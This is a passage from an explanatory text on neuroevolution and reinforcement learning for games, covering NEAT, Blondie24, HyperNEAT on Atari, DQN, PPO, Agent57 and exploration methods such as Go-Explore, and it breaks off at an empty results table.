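In each generation, NEAT compares every network with one representative of each species and places it in the first species that is close enough. If no species is close enough, the network starts a new one. NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, adds up the results for each species, and assigns offspring in proportion to these sums. Each sum equals the species' average fitness, so a species does not get more offspring just by being large.

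Suppose a population of 150 consists of an old species of 120 networks with an average fitness of 6 and a new one of 30 networks with an average of 4. With fitness sharing, offspring are divided in proportion to average fitness, so the old species gets 90 and the new one gets 60. Without sharing, they would be divided in proportion to total fitness, 720 to 120, and the new species would shrink to about 21. However, a species whose best fitness has not improved for 15 generations can no longer reproduce.

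### Testing the parts of NEAT

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT mainly on a control problem in which a network pushes a cart back and forth to balance two poles of different lengths. When the network also received the speeds of the cart and poles, NEAT needed an average of 3,600 attempts to find a solution, and the best earlier method, ESP, which used a fixed topology, needed 3,800. Without the speeds, NEAT needed 33,184 attempts and ESP 169,466. Most of this gap came from ESP getting stuck and restarting about four times per solution; otherwise, the two methods worked at similar rates.

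The researchers tested which parts of NEAT mattered by removing them one at a time, a procedure known as ablation. They used the easier version of the pole problem and counted a run as a failure if it found no solution within 1,000 generations. The average number of attempts covers only successful runs.

| Version | Average attempts | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
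| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species, random starting structures | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, 10 hidden nodes from the start | 30,239 | 80% |

Starting small and growing clearly mattered most. The version without crossover still solved the problem every time, with about 54% more attempts, so the researchers' conclusion that every part is necessary is too strong for crossover. The effect of species is harder to isolate. New structure could not survive without species, so the researchers had to give the version without them random starting structures as well. That version was only slightly slower than one with both random starting structures and species, but it failed five times as often. The researchers could not remove only the innovation numbers, because crossover and species both depend on them. All these results come from one control problem, so they do not show how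 much each part contributes in a game.

### Blondie24, a checkers player with a fixed structure

Evolution can also produce a strong player when people design the network's structure. Chellapilla and Fogel showed this for checkers in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (2001). Their network became known as Blondie24, after the username it played under online.

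The network scored positions, and an ordinary search program used the scores to choose moves. Its input was 32 numbers, one for each playable square: 1 for the player's own checker, −1 for an opponent's, 0 for an empty square, and K or −K for a king. The value of K evolved along with the weights. The researchers designed the first of three hidden layers to represent the spatial layout of the board, and fed the difference in pieces between the two sides directly to the output. Evolution set all 5,046 weights and biases (a bias is an adjustable number that a node adds to its input).

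Each generation began with 15 parents, and each parent produced one child by mutation. Every weight had its own mutation size, which also mutated, so the size of the changes could evolve separately for each weight. The 30 networks then each played five games as red against randomly chosen opponents from the population, looking four single moves ahead. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2, and the 15 networks with the most points became the next parents. Selection used only these totals, with no information about individual games or moves.

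After six months and 840 generations, the researchers entered the best network's moves in 165 online games against people. It usually looked eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and earned a rating of about 2,046, higher than 99.61% of the site's rated players. This made it an expert, one level below master, although the survey *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) describes it as master level. *Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 1999) describes an earlier network that reached 1,750 after 100 games. The 2001 network's best win was against a player rated 2,173, but the blog brainwagon points out that this opponent made a poor early move that lost a checker almost at once.

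The search program and the piece count could have accounted for much of this strength. Chellapilla and Fogel therefore played the network against a program that used the same search but judged positions only by counting pieces. When both searched to the same depth, the network won 10 of 14 games, lost 1 and drew 3. Another checkers program played out the unfinished games. When both had two minutes per move, the simpler program could look further ahead, and the network won 8, lost 2 and drew 4. Only the first result is statistically significant. The network had learned something about positions beyond the number of pieces, but the researchers could not identify what.

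### HyperNEAT and 61 Atari games

Blondie24's designers had to build the geometry of the board into the network by hand. HyperNEAT, an extension of NEAT, supplies the geometry through coordinates. Each node of the playing network has a position on a grid, such as a place on the screen. NEAT evolves a second, much smaller network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, which takes the coordinates of two nodes, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running the small network on every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers sets all the playing network's weights. The playing network's score in the game then becomes the small network's fitness. Because the small network combines functions such as bell curves and sine waves, it easily produces regular patterns. A bell curve of x₁ − x₂, for example, gives strong connections between nodes in the same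 column everywhere on the screen. A few evolved numbers can therefore describe hundreds of thousands of weights. *Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (2020) notes that researchers also applied HyperNEAT to checkers.

*A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) compared HyperNEAT and NEAT with two methods that evolve only weights. The first, which the paper calls conventional neuroevolution, was a plain genetic algorithm with crossover and species. The second was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which directions to search in. For each of 61 games, a population of 100 networks evolved for 150 generations. An episode lasted at most 50,000 frames, or about 13 minutes of play.

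The networks received one of three inputs. The first gave the positions of objects, which the researchers had identified by playing each game and saving pictures of the objects they saw. The second gave the colours of a coarse version of the screen. The third was random noise, unrelated to the game but the same in every episode. The table shows how many standard deviations each method's score was above or below the average for a game, averaged over all 61 games. Scores are missing where a method needed too much computation.

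| Method | Objects | Screen colours | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.67 | – | 0.09 |
| HyperNEAT | 0.34 | −0.46 | −0.78 |
| CMA-ES | 0.21 | – | – |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 0.08 | – | −0.12 |

With objects as input, NEAT did significantly better than both methods that evolved only weights. Only HyperNEAT could handle the screen colours, which required networks with more than 900,000 weights. However, its advantage over networks given noise as input was not significant. According to *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018), networks with screen input had the best score in 5 of the 61 games, and networks with noise in 7.

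A network that sees only noise can score well because the Atari emulator started every game the same way and added no randomness. If the noise is also the same each time, evolution can find a network that turns it into a fixed sequence of moves that happens to work. A high score in such a game doesn't prove that the network responds to what is happening. NEAT's significantly higher scores when it was given objects instead of noise suggest that it did learn to respond to them.

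Conventional neuroevolution, the simplest method, beat the best recorded human score in three games. It scored 252 in Bowling against 237, 99,800 in Kung Fu Master against 65,130, and 407,876 in Video Pinball against 56,851. None of these scores depended on evolving the network's structure. In Kung Fu Master, the player stayed in one place and hit enemies as they arrived instead of exploring the map.

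Hausknecht and colleagues report endless scoring loops in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull. Only the limit of 50,000 frames kept these scores finite. In Krull, HyperNEAT found a circuit through several screens, and on each lap the player earned an extra life and then lost it. In Elevator Action, the player repeated a series of timed jumps and ducks. According to the project's demonstration page from UT Austin, bullets sometimes hit this player and started the death animation without killing it, possibly because of a bug.

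### Training robots in NERO

In Neuroevolving Robotic Operatives, or NERO, evolution is part of the game. The player trains a team of robots and then sends it into battle against another player's team. Each robot has its own network, which receives the distances to obstacles and the directions of enemies. The player sets up exercises and decides which behaviour to reward, and so controls the fitness measure while the robots learn.

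Ordinary NEAT replaces a whole generation at once, which would make every robot on the field suddenly change its behaviour. NERO uses a real-time version, rtNEAT, that replaces one poor performer at a time with a child of two good ones, so the player can watch the team improve gradually. Risi and Togelius point out that it is hard to predict what behaviour such learning will produce, which conflicts with how studios usually design commercial games. NERO avoids this conflict by making the training the player's task.

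### MarI/O and a single level

The video maker SethBling brought NEAT to a wide audience in June 2015 with MarI/O, a program that learned to finish a level of Super Mario World. The input to its networks was a grid of 13 by 13 squares around Mario, read from the game's memory. Solid squares had the value 1, enemies −1 and empty squares 0. The outputs were eight controller buttons. Fitness was the furthest distance Mario had moved to the right, minus half a point for each frame of play, plus a bonus of 1,000 for reaching the end. The program finished the level after 34 generations of about 300 networks each, which amounted to thousands of attempts.

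MarI/O showed that NEAT could learn this level, but not that it could learn to play the game in general. Every attempt started from the same saved position, and fitness didn't depend on performance on other levels. The input grid showed obstacles and enemies, so the winning network may have learned some reactions that would work on other levels. But it could also have fitted its jumps to this one course, as the Atari networks did with noise. Only tests on levels not used in training could show which it had done.

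### Networks that test games

In *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues (2023) report that NEAT performs very well with small to moderate-sized networks, but that newer gradient-based methods outperform evolution on Atari games. One current use of NEAT is software testing. A conventional test sends a program a fixed series of inputs, but this often fails in games because enemies and objects may appear in different places each time. A network evolved with NEAT can react to these changes and still reach the part of the program under test.

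The test generator Neatest does this for games written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. It takes one statement or branch of the game's code as a target (a branch is one of the paths the program can follow after a condition) and uses NEAT to evolve a network whose play makes the program reach it. As van Cuyck, Feldmeier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution*, the score measures the remaining distance:

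f = A + B/(B + 1)

A counts the conditions that still separate the run from the target, and B measures how far the first unmet condition is from being true. B is always below 1, so meeting one more condition counts for more than any progress towards the next. A network joins the test suite only if it also reaches the target in repeated runs with different random events. This rules out networks that have only memorised one course of play.

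Neatest has trouble when the direct way to a target is blocked. In the game Create Your World, the player has to touch a door behind a wall. Networks that move straight towards the door score well but get stuck at the wall, because going around it means first moving further away. Neatest also treats every branch as equally important, so it takes too long on programs with thousands of branches.

Van Cuyck and colleagues therefore let a tester describe the desired play as a short chain of states, such as two waypoints around the wall followed by the next level. Neatest then evolves networks to reach these states rather than to reach particular lines of code. If the target is the next level and a network has reached the first waypoint but is 3 units from the second, A is 1 and f is 1 + 3/4 = 1.75. On 13 games, with 30 runs per experiment and five hours of search per run, this approach increased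 the share of branches reached by 7%, although the networks no longer aimed for branches directly. The improvement depends on human guidance, because the tester has to know roughly how to play the game and write down the steps.

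## Reinforcement learning: from delayed scores to better moves

A tester may give Neatest waypoints as intermediate goals because the final target alone gives evolution too little guidance. Reinforcement learning can produce intermediate scores without a person. The network learns to predict how much reward is still to come, so a move that raises the prediction can count as good long before the reward arrives. Value-learning methods estimate the worth of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of the actions directly, usually with the help of predictions of future reward.

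### Correcting an estimate with a later one

The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted return a player can expect after taking action a in state s and then playing as well as possible. A player who knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state, but a learner has to estimate them from play.

It could wait until the end of the episode and compare each estimate with the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning makes the comparison after a single move. By then the player knows the reward r and the new state s′, and it already has estimates for the actions available there. The reward plus the discounted value of the best next action is a second estimate of the same return. The difference between the two estimates is the temporal-difference error:

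δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here "max" picks the highest value among the actions a′ in the new state. If the move ends the episode, nothing follows and that term is 0. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how far it moves.

A later guess can correct an earlier one because it includes a reward the player has actually received and has one step less to predict. On the last move of an episode, the target is just the reward, so accurate values appear first at the end of the game and spread backwards. The discount also helps, because with γ = 0.9 an error of 1 in the later estimate shifts the earlier one's target by only 0.9. When the values are correct, each state's value equals its target on average, a relation known as the Bellman equation. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and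 colleagues explain in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that estimates converge to the true values if a program keeps a separate one for every state and repeatedly updates them with this equation.

### Three walks through the corridor

Suppose a player in the corridor game walks straight from cell 1 to the exit in cell 4, three times in a row. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0. The table gives the value of moving right in each cell after each episode.

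| Episode | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.125 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 2.25 | 4.375 |

In the first episode, the moves out of cells 1 and 2 earn nothing and lead to cells whose values are still 0, so their errors are 0. The move out of cell 3 earns 5, so its error is 5 and its value rises by half of that, to 2.5. In the second episode, the move out of cell 2 leads to cell 3, where the best action is now worth 2.5. The target is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, and the value for cell 2 rises halfway to it, to 1.125. The value for cell 1 first changes in the third episode, when it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.125, or about 0.506. If the player kept taking the same route, the three values would approach 4.05, 4.5 and 5.

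A method that waited for the full return would have credited all three moves after the first episode, so it would have learned this simple game faster. Its disadvantage is that in games with dice or unpredictable enemies, the full return includes all the luck in the rest of the episode. The temporal-difference target includes the luck of only one step, plus an estimate that already averages over earlier episodes. Temporal-difference learning can also reuse values learned on other routes, so a player who later reached cell 2 from a new direction would not have to walk to the exit to learn that cell 2 is worth something.

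After the three walks, the value of moving left in cell 1 is still 0, because the player has never tried it. A player who always took the action with the highest value would never find the coin. Most Q-learning programs therefore take a random action some of the time. If this player steps left for the coin, comes back and steps left again, the value of moving left in cell 1 rises to 0.5 and then to about 0.85, above the 0.506 for moving right. The occasional random moves do not distort the estimates, because the target uses the value of the best next action even if the player then takes a different one.

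### Deep Q-networks

The corridor needs a table of eight values, two for each of the four cells in which the player can move. An Atari screen has far too many possible pictures for a table, so a neural network has to estimate the values, which is riskier. Mnih and colleagues recount that attempts in chess, Go and checkers to repeat TD-Gammon's success had gone less well. They add that theorists had shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without settling. Most researchers had turned to simpler functions with better guarantees that the estimates would settle. Plaat recalls that many people considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games until DeepMind's Atari results appeared in 2013.

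DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four screen images as input, because a single image cannot show, for instance, which way a ball is moving. The first layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture, so the same weights can detect an object wherever it appears. The last layer outputs a value for each possible action (4 to 18, depending on the game), so one pass through the network evaluates them all. Training changes the weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error.

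DQN stores the most recent million steps of play in a replay memory, recording the state, action, reward and next state for each. For each update, the program draws 32 stored steps at random instead of using the latest ones. Successive frames of a game are very similar, so learning from them in order would push the weights in one direction for a long time. It would also create a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, the new data come mostly from the left side of the screen, and if it starts to favour moving right, they come mostly from the right. Random draws mix old and new behaviour and let the program use each step many times. Because the stored steps include moves the present network would not make, DQN needs a method that can learn from such moves, which is why it uses Q-learning.

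*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented a second version of DQN, which added a target network. In the corridor table, raising the value of cell 2 does not change the value of cell 3. In a network the two share weights, so the same update probably raises cell 3 as well. That raises the target for cell 2, so its value has to rise again, and both values can keep growing. DQN therefore computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network, the target network, and replaces that copy only after a fixed number of updates. The delay makes runaway growth much less likely, although there is no theoretical guarantee against it.

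The researchers also changed the rewards during training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same learning rate would suit games with very different scores. But in the corridor game, the coin and the exit would then both have counted as 1, and the network could not have learned that the exit is worth five times as much.

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers switched off the replay memory. They tested every combination of replay on or off and target network on or off, with three learning rates.

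DQN's learned values can change before the score changes. In Seaquest, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back after the enemy disappeared. In Pong, all the actions had values of about 0.7 while the ball was still on its way. When the paddle had to move up to meet the ball, the value of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 for losing the point, while the value of "up" stayed high.

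### DQN's scores and failures

In 2013, DQN learned seven games, using the same settings and 10 million frames of training for each. The table compares its scores with those of random play, a human expert after about two hours of practice, and HyperNEAT networks that received the positions of objects on the screen.

| Game | Random | Human | DQN, average | DQN, best episode | HyperNEAT, best episode |
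|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,184 | 3,616 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 225 | 52 |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 661 | 106 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 1,740 | 920 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 1,075 | 1,720 |

DQN's average beat HyperNEAT's best episode in every game except Space Invaders. The comparison favours HyperNEAT because its networks could rely on a fixed sequence of moves, while DQN took a random action 5% of the time even in testing. DQN beat the human in three games. It was furthest behind the human in Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the need for long-term strategies.

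In the 2015 study, DeepMind trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same layout, algorithm and settings throughout. The researchers had chosen the settings through informal trials on five games and then kept them fixed for the other 44. Each network trained for 50 million frames. It received only every fourth frame, and the program repeated the last action in between, so this corresponds to 200 million frames on the screen, or about 38 days of play.

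To compare games with different scoring, the researchers set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

With the averages from 2013, this gives about 560% for Breakout and 6% for Seaquest. The tester in the 2015 study practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes, without sound. DQN played 30 episodes, also of up to five minutes, with varied starts.

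DQN outscored the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in 43 of the 49 games and reached at least 75% of the tester's level in 29. "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" counts 75% as human-level, so the claim in its title applies to those 29 games and is based on one person's average score. DQN did best relative to the tester in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout, where it learned to tunnel around the side of the wall.

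The other 20 games fell below the mark. Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, came last, followed by Private Eye, Gravitar, Frostbite and Asteroids. Ms. Pac-Man, Bowling, Venture and Seaquest were also among the ten weakest. Seaquest had been one of the five games used to choose the settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its low score. Q\*bert and Space Invaders, which had been weak in 2013, now passed the mark. But the network was also larger, the training was longer and the human scores were new, so the change cannot be credited to the target network alone.

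### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method has a network that outputs the probabilities of the actions, and it adjusts these probabilities by results. The basic version is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The player finishes an episode, and the program computes

g = Σ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

and changes the weights θ to θ + αg. Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the action aₜ it took in state sₜ, and Gₜ is the return from that step onwards. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight, so ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more probable. The return decides how far they go. The logarithm compensates for how often actions occur: the player takes an unlikely action less often, but each time it does, the push is larger in proportion to the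 action's probability.

In the corridor game, suppose that going left on the first move from cell 1 always leads to the coin loop and an undiscounted return of 10, while going right always leads to the exit and an undiscounted return of 5. A single number z sets the probability of going right on that move, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so p is 0.5 when z = 0. At that point, the slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.5, and the slope of the log-probability of going left is −p = −0.5.

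If the player goes right and the learning rate is 0.1, z rises by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of going right increases to 0.56. The worse action has become more likely because its return was positive. If the player goes left, z falls by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. On average over both choices, z falls by 0.125, which is the correct direction, but a single update can move it the wrong way.

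Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise. With the average return of 7.5 as the baseline, going right counts as −2.5 and going left as +2.5. Now z falls by 0.125 whichever way the player goes. The average update is the same as before, and in this small example the noise is gone.

The estimated advantage, usually written Â, is the return minus the value the player could expect in that state. It measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual play there. In a real game, the expected value differs from state to state, so a second network, or a second output of the same network, learns to predict it. The policy is called the actor and the value estimate the critic. A3C, whose Atari scores served as a comparison for the evolutionary methods, is an actor-critic method of this kind.

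The critic also removes the need to wait for the end of the episode. With V(s) as its estimate for state s, the error after one move,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

is already an estimate of the advantage. Take the values of moving right after the third walk through the corridor as the critic's estimates. Moving right from cell 2 then has an advantage of 0.9 × 4.375 − 2.25, or about 1.69, and moving left has one of about −1.79. Neither move earns any reward, yet the policy can already learn to prefer the first.

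A one-step estimate is distorted by any mistake the critic makes, while an estimate based on all the later rewards varies with the luck in those rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a compromise that adds up the errors of successive steps with shrinking weights, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …. When λ = 0, only the first error counts. When λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving the actual rewards and the estimate at the end of the recorded stretch.

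### What clipping prevents in PPO

An ordinary policy-gradient method uses each batch of play for one update and then discards it, because the batch describes how the old policy played. Using it several times would save play, but Schulman and colleagues found that this often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their method, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, permits repeated use by limiting what each batch can reward. It adjusts the weights to increase

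L(θ) = average of min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ)

The average runs over all the recorded steps t, and the symbols mean the following:

- θ is the list of the network's weights.
- ρₜ is the probability the new policy gives to the action taken at step t, divided by the probability the old policy gave it. It is 1 before the first update.
- Âₜ is the estimated advantage of that action.
- ε is the width of the permitted range, for example 0.2. It has nothing to do with the noise ε in evolution strategies.
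- "clip" replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and a ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε.
- "min" takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the action's estimated advantage was +2. The table shows how much this step contributes to L as the new policy makes the action more likely.

| New probability | Ratio ρ | Without clipping | With clipping |
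|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Without clipping, every further pass over the batch would push the probability towards 1. But the +2 may have come from one lucky episode. If the probability reached 0.99, the player would rarely try the alternative, and new episodes would contain little evidence to correct the mistake. With clipping, the contribution stops growing at a probability of 0.6. Raising the probability further takes a fresh batch in which the action again does better than expected.

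For an action with an advantage of −2, lowering its probability below 0.4 brings no further gain. Taking the minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If the probability of this bad action rose to 0.9, the clipped product would be −2.4 and the unclipped one −3.6. PPO uses the lower value, −3.6, so the slope that pushes the probability back down remains. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not strictly forbid one, since other steps in the batch may still move the same weights.

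Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, on a scale where 0 is the initial random policy's score and 1 is the best result. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. The best version that replaced clipping with a penalty for changing the policy scored 0.74. The version with neither scored −0.39, which was negative only because of very poor results on one task, a two-legged runner.

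*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last 100 episodes, however, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO thus learned faster but usually did not finish with the highest score. Its simplicity helps to explain why it spread. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* calls PPO a standard algorithm in the field, but adds that researchers often use more specialised methods for higher performance.

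### Atari results since DQN

Later programs have far surpassed DQN's scores, but their headline figures are hard to compare because they summarise the games in different ways. Suppose a program has normalised scores of 5, 40, 90, 110, 150, 300, 900 and 6,000% on eight games. Its mean is 949%, most of it from one game. Its median is 130%. Its interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest, is 162.5%. None of these figures shows that the program can barely play the first game.

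For this reason, DeepMind (2020) judged its program Agent57 by the 5th percentile of its scores, which is near its third-worst result on the usual set of 57 games. Agent57 scored above 110% on this measure, while earlier programs with high averages remained far below 100%. DQN's successors had consistently failed at four games: Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, which require extensive exploration, and Solaris and Skiing. According to Codesota's *Atari 2600*, a public leaderboard, Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline, which is an average score rather than a record, in all 57 games.

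After Agent57, researchers tried to reach the same level with less play. Codesota reports that a later program, MEME, passed the human baseline in every game within 390 million frames and had a mean score of 4,087% after a billion. It also reports that another program, LBC, had a mean of about 10,078% after a billion frames and broke 24 human world records. Codesota's leaderboard ranks means, medians and interquartile means together, so a program's rank is not very informative.

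A much stricter test, Atari 100k, uses 26 games and allows only 100,000 decisions in each, which is just under two hours of play at four frames per decision. Its scores measure how quickly a program learns, not how well it could eventually play. EfficientZero, published in 2021, exceeded the human baseline in both mean and median score across the games. It learns a model that predicts the consequences of its actions and uses the model to look ahead, so it learns more from each real move.

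A program can also learn the learning rule. Researchers designed Q-learning, REINFORCE and PPO by hand, but *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that learned both what a player should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The program learned this rule in toy environments and found its own alternative to value functions. Players trained with the rule also made some progress on Atari games, even though the rule came from much simpler environments.

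Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, took this much further with DiscoRL. Some of the predictions in the rule they discovered are about what will happen a moderate time ahead, such as whether a large reward is coming or how uncertain the policy's choices will be. The Disco57 version reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari after 200 million frames, or 1,386% on the scale used above. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this was better than any earlier hand-designed rule.

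The score covers only the middle half of the games, so Disco57 may not beat people in all of them. Disco57 was also discovered by training on the same 57 games, so although each new player starts with random weights, the rule that trains it has already been fitted to Atari. The rule's success on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack is more telling, because those games played no part in its discovery. Disco103, a version discovered using a wider range of environments, performed better still.

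### A policy gradient in Generals.io

Hand-designed learning rules such as PPO can still produce new results. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used PPO to train a network to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand their territory across a grid, see only the cells near their own, and try to capture each other's base. The network started with random weights and trained against itself. Its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

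With the bases at their normal distance, random play hardly ever captured one, so the network had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers began with bases 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in five stages. They also trained only on the steps with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, which halved the time for each round of training. For matches, they used a running average of the network's weights because it played consistently better than the latest weights.

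Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program then spent two months on the game's public one-on-one ladder, where it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These figures measure strength against real opponents, whereas an Atari score compares two players who never face each other.

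## Exploration when rewards are rare

The Generals.io researchers could move the bases closer together until random play captured one. Many games can't be adjusted this way. Suppose a game gives its only reward after 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. A player who chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. Every other attempt scores 0, so a player who makes 19 correct choices gets the same score as one who fails at the first.

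If the player could save the game after ten correct choices and continue from there, it would need about 1,024 attempts for each half, or roughly 2,000 in total instead of a million. A small reward after the tenth choice would help in a similar way, because the player could learn the first half before searching for the rest. In a real game nobody has marked the halfway point, so most exploration methods treat anything new as possible progress. They either reward the player for reaching it or save it as a place to continue from.

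### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores 24 rooms arranged as a pyramid. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps required before the first reward. The player climbs down a ladder, jumps onto a pole and then onto a raised platform, climbs down another ladder, walks left, jumps to avoid an enemy, and climbs one more ladder to a golden key. Each step takes several joystick actions.

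In Montezuma's Revenge, an average human scores 4,753. DQN, which explored by taking occasional random actions, scored 0 after 200 million frames, and the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues also scored 0. Two methods can both score 0 even when one gets further than the other, so researchers also count the rooms a player has visited.

### Rewarding novelty

Novelty search, an evolutionary method that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the game score and selects networks for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first decides how to describe behaviour, for example by the place where a robot stops in a maze. The program then compares each network's behaviour with that of the current population and an archive of past networks. A network's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

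novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 2 metres from its two nearest neighbours scores 1.5. A robot that stops 6 and 8 metres away scores 7, even if it is further from the exit.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two deceptive mazes, where the direct way towards the exit leads into dead ends. If fitness measures closeness to the exit, the robots get stuck in these dead ends, as Neatest's networks did at the wall in Create Your World. Under novelty search, a dead end is no longer novel once several robots have stopped there, so selection favours robots that go elsewhere. In the harder maze, novelty search reached the exit in almost every run, while selection for closeness rarely did.

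Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, that a behaviour with a low score can be a stepping stone to a better one. A maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a search that keeps finding new ones will probably reach the exit. But a large game offers far more ways to behave differently, and most of them are useless.

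Reinforcement learning usually keeps the game's reward and adds a bonus for novelty:

total reward = r + βb

Here b is the bonus and β sets its weight. One common choice is b = 1/√N, where N is the number of times the player has visited that state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Because exactly the same screen may never appear twice, programs estimate N from similar screens.

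A curiosity bonus uses prediction error instead of a count. A second network predicts the next observation, and b is the size of its error. The network predicts familiar situations well, so the bonus is small there and larger in new situations. With either kind of bonus, the designer has to choose β carefully. If it is too small, the player explores too little, and if it is too large, the player neglects the game's own reward.

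Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that such methods have two further weaknesses. They call the first detachment. Suppose a player explores the start of a left-hand passage, then switches to one on the right. By the time it finishes there, it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored part of the left passage, and it has already used up the bonuses that would lead it back.

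The second weakness is derailment, which happens when exploratory actions prevent the player from returning to a distant place. If the way back takes 100 exact actions and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the chance that none is replaced is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

### How Go-Explore returns to earlier positions

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and separates returning from exploring:

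1. Choose a situation from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely chosen before.
2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each action has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the player tends to keep going in one direction.
4. Add every new situation to the archive. If the player has reached a known situation with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

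The archive cannot hold every possible screen, so Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells. It shrinks each picture and reduces the number of grey levels, then puts pictures that look identical into the same cell. If the cells are too fine, almost every frame counts as new and the archive becomes unmanageable, but if they are too coarse, screens that show real progress fall into the same cells as earlier ones. Go-Explore therefore keeps adjusting the resolution as it finds new screens.

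This phase produces sequences of actions, which can fail if the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase, called robustification, trains a network to reproduce the successes under varying conditions. The network starts near the end of a recorded sequence, and its starting point moves back towards the beginning as it improves. The game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so memorising the sequence is not enough. The recordings serve as demonstrations, as in imitation learning, but they come from the program's own search instead of from human players.

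The table shows the trained networks' average scores on six of the study's 11 difficult games. The cells were based only on shrunken screen images.

| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
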